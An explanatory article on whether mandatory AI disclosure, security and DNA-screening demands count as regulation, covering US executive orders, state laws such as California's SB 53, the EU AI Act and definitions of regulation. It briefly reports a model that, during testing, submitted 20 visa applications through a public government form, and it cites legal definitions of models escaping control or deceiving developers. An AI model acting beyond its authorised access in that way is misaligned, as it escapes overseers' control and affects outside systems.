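# Mandatory AI model disclosure and security requirements as a form of regulation

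## What governments ask of AI developers and why the label is disputed

Since about 2023, governments have made three kinds of demand in the name of AI safety and security. They ask AI developers to disclose information about their models and to meet security standards meant to stop outsiders from stealing a model and stop the model from breaking into other people's computers. They also ask for checks on orders of synthetic DNA, because a capable model might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Some governments put these demands into law and call them regulation. Others, especially the US federal government, make similar demands while promising fewer rules and lighter burdens.

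Two American statements from 2026 show why the label "regulation" is disputed. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). In its first section he credited the country's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". On 9 October leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body on AI policy ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI), told AI companies that they must report security incidents involving their models and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote in a statement that Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

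The two statements may be compatible, because a government can add one rule while cutting many others, and the phrase "overly burdensome" does not cover all regulation. But the officials cited no statute and named no penalty in October, so it is hard to tell whether the companies had received a regulation or a firm request.

### The three demands

Most of the demands concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and the few companies that train them, known as frontier developers. Capability is hard to measure and the frontier keeps moving, so US lawmakers often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in. Some add a threshold for cost or revenue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the US compute thresholds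 to a Biden administration executive order. The European Union sets its threshold lower and can also designate smaller models directly.

Disclosure is the most common demand. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

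A developer can also disclose to the government alone. In pre-release testing, government evaluators get access to a model before the public does and probe it for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They may also try to jailbreak it, which means getting around the developer's guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to such testing in 2024 with the US government's AI testing office, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The public learns little from such testing. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

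Security standards start with protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor it, so a single theft could undo much of the work that a safety framework describes. CSIS found physical or cybersecurity measures against unauthorized access in eight of the nine frameworks it reviewed, including New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027. CSIS found it surprising that the ninth, a proposal from Anthropic, had none.

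In 2026, security concerns widened to include models getting out of developers' systems as well as people breaking into them. At a meeting with US officials on 3 December about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, six companies agreed to announce controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

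Synthesis screening falls mostly on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. A laboratory that needs a stretch of DNA can send the sequence to a commercial supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. A supplier that screens compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and verifies the customer's identity. The reasoning is that someone who gets instructions from a model still has to obtain the physical material. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 would require laboratories that take federal research money to buy from suppliers that screen.

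### Statutes, agency rules and executive orders

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between statutes, agency rules and executive orders in the United States. Congress passes statutes. A statute can give an agency the power to issue rules, which bind private companies much as the statute does. The agency usually has to publish a draft, take public comments and give its reasons. The president issues executive orders, which are instructions to the executive branch. An order does not normally bind a private company unless a statute authorizes it.

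The main requirement of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, was that developers of models that posed risks to national security give the Commerce Department "vital information", including safety test results, before release. The authority for this came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president impose certain controls on the domestic economy, as Axios explained in *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation. The Commerce Department would not say which companies had to comply.

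Trump's Executive Order 14434, of 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), it imposes no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty. It also leaves in place the legal definition of artificial intelligence, which only Congress can change.

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, as lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore confirm in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Federal officials who want something from an AI developer must therefore rely on an older law written for another purpose or ask the developer to cooperate voluntarily. State legislatures can pass their own laws, and California, New York and Illinois have done so.

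### US policy from 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110. By late January 2024 his administration is putting its reporting duty into effect, as Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests*.
- January 2025: Trump revokes the order on his first day in office. Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* (2026), read this as a sign that he wanted a lighter touch. Days later he signs Executive Order 14179, which tells agencies to review what they did under Biden's order and to undo whatever stands in the way of American leadership in AI.
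- July 2025: The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan. Its three pillars, as listed in New Space Economy's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Promote Advanced AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), are faster innovation, domestic infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order against state AI laws, which sets up a task force to challenge them in court. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats the order of June 2026 as building on this one.
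- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considers a government review of such models before release.
- June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, under which developers may volunteer their models for early government access. Ten days later the government uses export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals from two models.
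- September and October 2026: Six companies sign the Accord, and Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force. Anthropic then discloses that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, and the Force issues its statement on incident reporting.

The policy shift of 2026 looks less abrupt in light of the Action Plan. The plan opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation" and recommended that agencies limit AI funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective. It also called for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, and for "constant vigilance" against misuse and theft. CSIS counted 55 uses of the word "security" in the plan. Deregulation and security could coexist in the plan as long as no model forced a choice between them. CSIS places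 the limit of the deregulatory policy at about that point, where a model crosses a capability threshold that voluntary arrangements did not anticipate.

Observers disagreed about how much the June order changed federal policy. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw a "fundamental shift" from a hands-off approach. The Cravath lawyers interviewed by Slaughter and May called the order, together with the export-control action, a marked departure. The Congressional Research Service thought the order broadly continued the existing federal approach of voluntary evaluations and partnerships, but shifted attention from safety to security.

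These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Cameron was looking at the government's interest in new models, which had clearly grown, while the Congressional Research Service was looking at the legal instrument, which had hardly changed. The baseline is also in dispute. Cameron described Biden's approach as voluntary too, which is hard to reconcile with a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act.

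### What depends on the label

The dispute over the word "regulation" matters because, in US law, how a demand is classified decides what the government must do before making it. In late 2026, for example, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, would make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), the SEC could issue staff guidance and have its staff question companies whose filings used the old term. To create a binding requirement, it would probably have to go through rulemaking, with an analysis of costs and benefits. It would also risk a lawsuit on the ground that the government was compelling speech. A company might well change the same words under either route, but only rulemaking comes with a public analysis of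 what the change costs.

The same gap exists for frontier models. Nobody has to publish an estimate of what a voluntary framework costs, even though taking part places burdens on companies. The Congressional Research Service expected that companies joining the June framework might face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Delay is also a burden, and companies evidently saw it as one even though the window for government access was voluntary. The lawyers told Slaughter and May that officials cut the window from 90 days to 30 during drafting to meet industry concerns.

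The label also affects who can go to court. A company subject to a binding rule can ask a judge whether the agency had the power to issue it and followed the proper steps. A company that "volunteers" has much weaker formal grounds for complaint. In the June order, Trump stated that the section on frontier models should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, and he included the usual clause that the order creates no right enforceable against the government. Yet the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic both got the government's go-ahead before wide release that summer, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). If a developer feels that it needs this go-ahead, the absence of a licensing rule gives it little protection and probably makes the pressure harder to challenge. Insurance Journal (2026) concluded from the June action against Anthropic that the government was now willing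 to use extraordinary powers to compel AI developers.

The dispute over the label also means that an administration can claim to be firm before one audience and restrained before another. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the Accord of 29 September as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Less than three weeks later Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, said that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), which reported that remark, also described the Force as still considering mandatory incident reporting, although its leaders had told companies eight days earlier that reporting was not optional.

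In a memorandum of 13 October, Justice Department officials committed to advising on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Unless someone specifies how much burden is too much, the sponsor of almost any requirement can say it is not burdensome.

AI companies do not all oppose the label either. On the day of the June order, OpenAI called for a binding national framework, with mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI and independent audits. The Decoder suspected both real concern and self-interest, since mandatory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese models out of the US market. A company in OpenAI's position may benefit more from a clear legal duty that also binds its rivals than from a voluntary arrangement they can ignore.

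Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Force, stated the administration's preference on 4 November when he warned that, without a framework that gave the public confidence in the companies, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry. Reuters reported in *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* that he also promised the Force would soon publish a list of all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI labs. The Force would have to decide whether to include its own October demand in that list.

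## What makes a government demand a regulation

Whether the Super Intelligence Force should put its own October demand on a list of regulations depends on the meaning of "regulation", a word that "has escaped a clear definition", as Orbach wrote in *What Is Regulation?*. Scholars want to understand how governments and other bodies steer conduct, so they mostly define regulation by what it does. Lawmakers want to decide which government actions must go through a set procedure, so they need wording that an agency lawyer can check a document against. A demand can easily meet one kind of definition but not the other.

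### Definitions from regulatory theory

Many scholars start from the American sociologist Philip Selznick's 1985 definition of regulation as "sustained and focused control" by a public agency over activities that the community values. *What is regulation?* (Koop and Lodge, 2015) names it as one of the few definitions with appeal across disciplines. The definition excludes a single telephone call from an official, which is not sustained, and the influence of custom or fashion, which is not focused. It also excludes most of criminal law, which prohibits activities the community does not value, such as burglary.

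In 2002, the British legal scholar Julia Black proposed a broader definition of regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others". The regulator must measure conduct against a stated standard or aim and have at least a rough idea of the result it wants. It need not be a public agency, so a private body that certifies timber can regulate timber companies. The attempt also need not succeed, so a rule that changes nothing counts as a failed regulation, whereas it would not count as regulation under a definition that requires actual control.

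Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin took their account of regulation from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. They divide control into three components: setting standards, gathering information and modifying behaviour. In a thermostat, someone sets a temperature, a sensor measures the room and a switch turns the heating on or off. Without the sensor, the heating may still run, but nothing controls the temperature. Black included the same components in her definition, but only as things that regulation "may involve".

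In 1995 the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, defined regulation by its legal form, as "the full range of legal instruments" through which governing institutions impose obligations or constraints on private conduct. These instruments include constitutions, statutes, licences, codes and some administrative guidance. The definition does not require monitoring or enforcement.

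These definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. A statute that nobody monitors or enforces counts as regulation under the OECD's definition, but it lacks two of the three components that Hood and his colleagues require. If a trade association writes a safety code, inspects its members and expels those who fall short, Black would call that regulation, but Selznick would not because no public agency takes part.

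The political scientist Kenneth Meier defined regulation more broadly, as "any attempt by the government to control the behavior of citizens, corporations, or subgovernments". *Contemporary Regulatory Policy*, which quotes him, acknowledges that this may seem too broad, since all public policy aims at certain patterns of behaviour. Under this definition, every government demand on AI developers would count as regulation, including a polite written request.

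Koop and Lodge checked whether scholars disagree as much in practice as their definitions suggest. They took the twenty most-cited articles on regulation in each of six social sciences, which left 101 after they removed duplicates and eight articles on how people regulate their own emotions. Only 14 per cent contained an explicit definition, so Koop and Lodge usually had to infer the meaning from examples. All 101 articles treated regulation as intentional and included direct intervention in someone's conduct, and 98 per cent associated it with binding standards. Fewer explicitly included standard-setting (76 per cent), sanctions or rewards (60 per cent), or monitoring (58 per cent).

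Koop and Lodge concluded that scholars largely share a prototype of regulation, in which a public body sets binding standards for the economic activities of private actors, monitors them and punishes breaches. They could count only what scholars wrote down, and some who left out monitoring may have taken it for granted. The prototype still helps with disputed cases, because a government demand can resemble it more or less closely.

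### Definitions in US law

"Rule" and "regulation" are often used interchangeably in discussions of how US agencies make law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Rulemaking Process*. Statutes and orders define the terms more strictly because each definition triggers a different procedure.

The basic statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Section 551, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, defines a rule as an "agency statement of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, or describes the agency's own organization and procedure. An "order" is an agency's final decision in any matter other than rulemaking, including licensing. A "license" can be a permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission".

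In the Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a "rule," the words "or particular" mean that a rule can address a single company. The word "interpret" means that a rule need not create a new duty, since an agency can publish its reading of a statute. But the Act covers only federal authorities and expressly excludes Congress and the courts, so neither a federal statute nor California's disclosure law is a "rule" under it.

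President Bill Clinton chose a narrower definition in Executive Order 12866, which he signed in 1993 to organize White House review of new regulations. The text is in ASPE's *Executive Order #12866* (ASPE is the planning office of the US health department). Under section 3, a "regulation" or "rule" is an agency statement of "general applicability" and future effect that the agency intends "to have the force and effect of law". A letter to one company drops out, and so does guidance that the agency means only as advice. Clinton then excluded four groups of rules that would otherwise fit:

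- rules that an agency makes through a formal hearing on the record;
- rules on military or foreign affairs, except procurement rules and rules on importing or exporting non-defence goods and services;
- rules limited to an agency's own organization, management or personnel;
- any other category that the head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House unit that reviews regulations, decides to exempt.

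Because of the exception for exports, officials cannot avoid White House review of a general rule on selling commercial software abroad just by calling it foreign policy. OIRA would have to exempt the rule.

Clinton also left independent regulatory agencies, such as the SEC, out of the review. In February 2025, Trump issued an order that changed the definition of "agency" in Clinton's order (Federal Register, 2025). Independent agencies must now submit their draft regulations too, except those on monetary policy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025). If the SEC writes a rule on the term "super intelligence", it will have to submit the draft to the White House.

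### Notice and comment

To make a binding rule, an agency must normally follow the notice-and-comment procedure in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice cites the agency's legal authority and gives either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Interested people can then submit data, views and arguments, which the agency must consider. The agency publishes the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

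Under Executive Order 12866, agencies should weigh costs against benefits, consider not regulating, and in most cases give the public at least 60 days to comment. OIRA concentrates on "significant" actions, which include any that may lead to a rule that has an effect of $100 million a year or more, or that raises novel legal or policy issues. A first federal rule on frontier models would almost certainly be novel enough to count as significant, whatever it cost.

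The exemptions are wide. They include military and foreign affairs, agency management, and public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts, according to *Reg Map*, an official guide to rulemaking. Interpretive rules and general statements of policy are also exempt. The National Archives text adds an exception for "good cause", which applies when an agency finds the procedure impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

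Many of the demands on AI developers and DNA suppliers concern national security or federal money, so an agency could often skip notice and comment even for a binding rule. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which can only advise agencies, has urged them to use the procedure anyway, wherever appropriate, for rules under the military and foreign affairs exemption.

The Regulatory Flexibility Act, which protects small businesses and other small entities, essentially defines a "rule" as one for which the agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking, according to govinfo's *Government Organization and Employees*. An agency that lawfully skips that notice therefore also avoids the Act's small-business analysis.

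The Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn rules, has a "more expansive" definition of a rule than Executive Order 12866, according to the American Action Forum's *Recent Trump Executive Orders Fundamentally Restructure the Administrative State*. Executive Order 14192, Trump's 2025 deregulation order, has its own definition, and the Paperwork Reduction Act separately limits how agencies collect information.

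### Five questions to ask of a demand

Five questions bring the theoretical and the legal definitions together:

- Is there a duty? The law must oblige someone to comply. A strong wish on the part of an official is not enough.
- Is there a standard of conduct? Someone has to be able to tell what a company must do, and whether it has done it.
- Does the demand bind a class or one named party?
- Does anyone check compliance? The check can be an inspection, an audit, a report that an official reads or a complaint that an official investigates.
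- Does anything follow from breach? Fines are the obvious case, but a company can also lose a licence, a contract or a grant.

The questions about the standard, the check and the consequence correspond to the three components of control. If a demand has all three and officials keep it up over time, it is regulation in the broad sense, even if nobody is legally obliged to comply. The answers to the questions about the duty and the class mostly determine the legal form. A binding duty looks like a regulation under Executive Order 12866 if it covers a whole class, and more like an order or a licence if it covers one company, though under the APA a duty on one company may still be a rule.

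The answers do not add up to a score. A law with a clear standard and no enforcement is still law, and the OECD would still count it as regulation, but it mostly fails to regulate in practice. The test also does not cover who made the demand, which matters a great deal in US law but much less in regulatory theory.

### A nutrition label and a building code

US law requires most packaged foods to carry a nutrition label. The duty applies to food companies as a class, and the standard specifies which nutrients they must list and in what form. The Food and Drug Administration checks labels and, if one is missing or false, can warn the company or go to court to have the food seized. This is close to the scholars' prototype of regulation. But the labelling law does not ban any food, so a company may sell a breakfast cereal that is half sugar if the label gives the amount.

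A building code applies to the product itself. A city sets the width of staircases and the fire resistance of walls, sends an inspector to the site, and can stop the work or refuse to let anyone move in. Builders must follow the code even if they tell every buyer that the stairs are too narrow.

The five questions have nearly the same answers for both measures. The difference is that one governs what a company reveals and the other governs what a builder builds. So a measure can leave every product on the market and still be regulation in the broad sense. The building code is not a "rule" under the APA, because a city is not a federal agency, but most people would still say that builders are regulated.

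### Contracts, grants, taxes, crimes, pledges and threats

Governments have other ways of changing conduct, and each of them gets a different set of answers.

| Instrument | Is there a duty? | Is there a standard? | Whom does it bind? | Does anyone check? | What follows from breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement term | Only under the contract | Usually | Companies that sell to the government | The purchasing agency | Damages or a lost contract |
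| Funding condition | Only for those who take the money | Usually | Recipients | The funding agency | Repayment or a lost grant |
| Tax | To pay, not to change conduct | No | Anyone who does the taxed thing | The tax authority | Penalties for not paying |
| Criminal law | Yes | Yes, usually a prohibition | Everyone | Police, mostly afterwards | Prosecution |
| Voluntary pledge | No | Sometimes | Those who sign | Sometimes | Often only embarrassment |
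| Pressure by threat | No | Often unclear | Usually one party | The official who made the threat | Harm, perhaps under an unrelated law |

Procurement terms and funding conditions are the closest to regulation. The usual reason for distinguishing them is that a company can refuse the money. This matters for a company with many other customers, but much less for a university laboratory that depends on federal grants. The APA also counts withholding a grant as a sanction, since its definition of "sanction" includes "withholding of relief", and "relief" includes a grant of money. A funding condition with a standard and an inspector works as regulation, but only for those who accept the money.

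Scholars disagree about whether taxes count as regulation. The economist George Stigler included taxes and tariffs among the instruments of regulation, and a British government task force on better regulation included taxes and subsidies. The economist Roger Noll treated regulation as one method of control among several, with its own legal procedures. His view fits the test better, because a smoker who pays the cigarette tax hasn't broken a standard.

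Courts have also had to decide what counts as regulation. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a federal requirement to buy health insurance. Orbach notes that the justices divided over the meaning of "to regulate". A majority held that the requirement could not be justified as a regulation of commerce, but a different majority upheld the payment for going uninsured as a tax.

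Criminal law would pass all five questions, so regulation has to be distinguished from it by Selznick's condition that the activity be valued. Barry Mitnick, a scholar of regulation, described a regulated activity as worthwhile and in need of protection as well as control. Nearly every government that makes demands of frontier AI development sees it that way. The boundary between regulation and criminal law is not sharp, since many regulatory statutes carry criminal penalties. Koop and Lodge found that hardly any of the articles they surveyed discussed this boundary.

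A voluntary pledge can come close to regulation. In the same survey, 41 per cent of articles associated regulation with non-binding standards and none ruled them out. Black's definition covers a pledge if the signatories agree on a precise standard, let an outsider check compliance and accept a penalty for falling short. It does not cover a press release in which companies promise to be careful, because that has no usable standard and nobody to apply one.

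American lawyers call it jawboning when an official hints that a company will face an investigation or lose a contract unless it does what the official wants. Such pressure can change conduct faster than a rule. A single threat is a form of control, but it is not sustained and sets no standard for other companies. If officials repeat their threats, companies learn what prompts a threat and adjust in advance. The pattern then begins to work like a rule, though no agency has published a text or invited comments.

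### The argument that disclosure is not regulation

Some people accept most of this but deny that a duty to disclose is regulation. They argue that a disclosure law forbids nothing, so firms remain free to act as they choose, and that a measure that leaves firms free does not regulate them.

The view has some official support. In Executive Order 12866, Clinton told agencies to consider "alternatives to direct regulation", including "providing information upon which choices can be made by the public". In 1982, Stephen Breyer, who later joined the Supreme Court, placed disclosure requirements among the "alternatives to classical regulation". *Regulation Looking Backward Looking Forward*, a 2012 speech from the White House's regulatory review office, counted them among "noncoercive" tools.

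California's 2025 AI disclosure law drew similar descriptions. Global News Insight's *California’s landmark frontier AI law to bring transparency* said experts agreed that the law was "still far from actual regulation", and quoted one of them, Laura Caroli of CSIS, calling it "light touch regulation".

A law that requires food labels forbids the sale of unlabelled food, and usually forbids false labels too, so the claim that disclosure forbids nothing is not literally true. But the law does not forbid any particular recipe. Clinton's phrase covers both information the government publishes itself and information it orders others to publish. A government that runs its own crash tests and publishes the results imposes no duty on anyone. If it orders car makers to print the results on a sticker, it does impose a duty, and a federal agency must ordinarily issue a regulation to do this. In addition,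 an alternative to "direct" regulation may still be indirect regulation.

Disclosure requirements leave firms largely free to act. Firms can still choose what to make and how to make it, but they must disclose information about it. The 2012 description of disclosure as noncoercive makes most sense for consumers, since a shopper can read a cereal's label and still buy the cereal, while the company is required to print the label.

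How much freedom the company keeps in practice depends on what customers, investors, courts and officials do with the information. If they do nothing, the company can carry on as before. The evidence on whether disclosure changes conduct is mixed.

Scholars do not agree on how to classify this indirect effect. Koop and Lodge call an intervention indirect when its standards apply to the setting in which people choose rather than to the choice itself. Disclosure requirements are one of their examples. Of the articles they surveyed, 41 per cent counted indirect intervention as regulation, 4 per cent excluded it, and 55 per cent took no clear position. Agreement was weaker on this item than on any other.

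But a disclosure law also intervenes directly, because it sets a standard for the disclosure itself. A duty to publish a safety framework directly requires publication, in the hope that this will indirectly make development safer. Someone who doubts that indirect intervention counts as regulation could still accept the duty to publish as regulation of what companies reveal.

The remaining premise, that a measure regulates only if it takes away a firm's freedom to pursue its business, is the weakest. Selznick and Mitnick take nearly the opposite view, that governments regulate activities they want to continue and that an outright ban is not regulation. Heinzerling makes a broader objection in *What Is Regulation?*, arguing that many critics of regulation fixate on the directly coercive power of administrative agencies, although people control one another in a huge number of other ways. Even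 if she stretches the word too far, the premise still implies that inspections and record-keeping duties are not regulation, which most people who run a restaurant or a bank would dispute.

US officials have described disclosure as regulation when they wanted to use it. In June 2010 Cass Sunstein, then head of OIRA, sent agencies a memorandum titled *Disclosure and Simplification as Regulatory Tools* (Sunstein, 2010). A Department of Transportation summary with the same title describes the memorandum's principles as a way to "achieve regulatory objectives".

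Gathering information may even be the main goal of frontier AI regulation for now. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a main task of a "regulatory regime", and arguably the most important one at present, is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. Ball wrote this before joining the Trump White House's science and technology office.

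A different complaint is that disclosure is often too little. Annika Schoene, a researcher at Northeastern University, objected that under the California law "there is no enforceability even if the frameworks disclosed are problematic". Legal Planet's *Using Disclosure as a Smokescreen* (2010), responding to Sunstein's memorandum, warned against treating disclosure as a substitute for "more muscular forms of regulation". Both may be right, but weak regulation is still regulation, and comparing disclosure with "more muscular forms" presupposes that disclosure is one form of it.

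### How a legal "no" and a theoretical "yes" can both be right

Suppose that a federal agency requires every laboratory with a federal grant to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, audits the laboratories, and cuts off funding to those that refuse. In regulatory theory, this is plainly regulation of the laboratories, because officials set a standard, gather information and correct departures from it. But it may not count as a regulation for procedural purposes. The agency may not need notice and comment, because the APA exempts grants. If the agency writes the condition into a single award, the condition also lacks the general applicability that Executive Order 12866 requires.

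The legal definitions of regulation determine only which procedures the government must follow. Congress and presidents have had practical reasons to exclude some government actions from them, including speed, military secrecy and the government's wish to manage its own money. Those reasons have little to do with whether the people subject to a demand must change what they do.

Conversely, the APA's definition of a "rule" covers some statements that would not interest theorists of regulation. An agency statement about which of its offices handles which forms is a rule because the definition includes an agency's own organization and procedure, but it sets no standard for anyone outside the agency.

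The legal definition of a regulation is too narrow in some ways and too broad in others to show how much control a government has over AI developers. It is still the right test of whether an agency skipped a step the law requires. When officials say a demand is not a regulation, they may mean only that it didn't need notice and comment. Companies and voters are likely to think they mean that companies are free to refuse.

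## Disclosure laws for frontier models

Disclosure laws are binding on frontier developers, whereas an official's request may not be. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom used the disputed label of regulation in an autumn 2025 statement on the law, saying that California could "establish regulations to protect our communities" while its AI industry thrived, as Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reported. New York, Illinois and the European Union have comparable laws, but they differ on who checks a developer's claims and what the developer risks if those claims are wrong.

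### What a developer must do under SB 53

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million. To address opponents' concerns, legislators raised it and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

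Most of what a large developer must disclose concerns "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The definition doesn't cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice or a model that discriminates against job applicants.

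A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. The law doesn't specify how much risk is too much or which safeguards are good enough. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can lawfully weaken a promise as long as it gives a reason.

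A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every developer's report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that large developers commonly publish with a new model.

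The transparency report covers only models that a developer makes available to others. For risks from models in internal use, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. (The US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports of its own in 2024, but never finished the rule.)

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the law's narrow definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only above the high thresholds in the definition of catastrophic risk.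 Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's law would probably not require Anthropic to report the 20 visa applications that its model submitted to the State Department, since they injured nobody. Clayton cited that case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. A reporting rule that covered such cases would have to be broader than California's.

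SB 53 also protects some employees who might know what a developer's reports leave out. If a "covered employee" has reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities break the law or pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not prevent the employee from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, or punish the employee for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Covered employees are only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

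Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty. According to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025), the maximum is $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaches its own framework. The penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller ones have duties under the act but do not face these fines. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share.

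### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that they themselves judged to carry an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and in March 2026 signed the final version, which no longer contained the prohibition. By then lawmakers had replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where the most pro-regulatory bills failed and the laws that passed mostly mirrored what the industry already did.

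New York kept some stricter provisions. A developer has 72 hours to report a safety incident. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, reproduced by Public.Law, also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with a state office and has paid its "required share". The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its information changes materially.

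This is close to a licence as defined in the federal Administrative Procedure Act, whose definition includes registrations, although the act doesn't cover state offices. But a developer registers by supplying information and paying, and does not have to prove that its model is safe.

Illinois took up an idea that California had dropped. Its law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028.

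The EU AI Act covers more models than the American laws and requires more of their developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". Providers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and secure the model. A chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. The duty to reduce risks goes beyond disclosure, since a provider that has published everything can still breach it.

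| Law | Key date | Main figures | Who can check the disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
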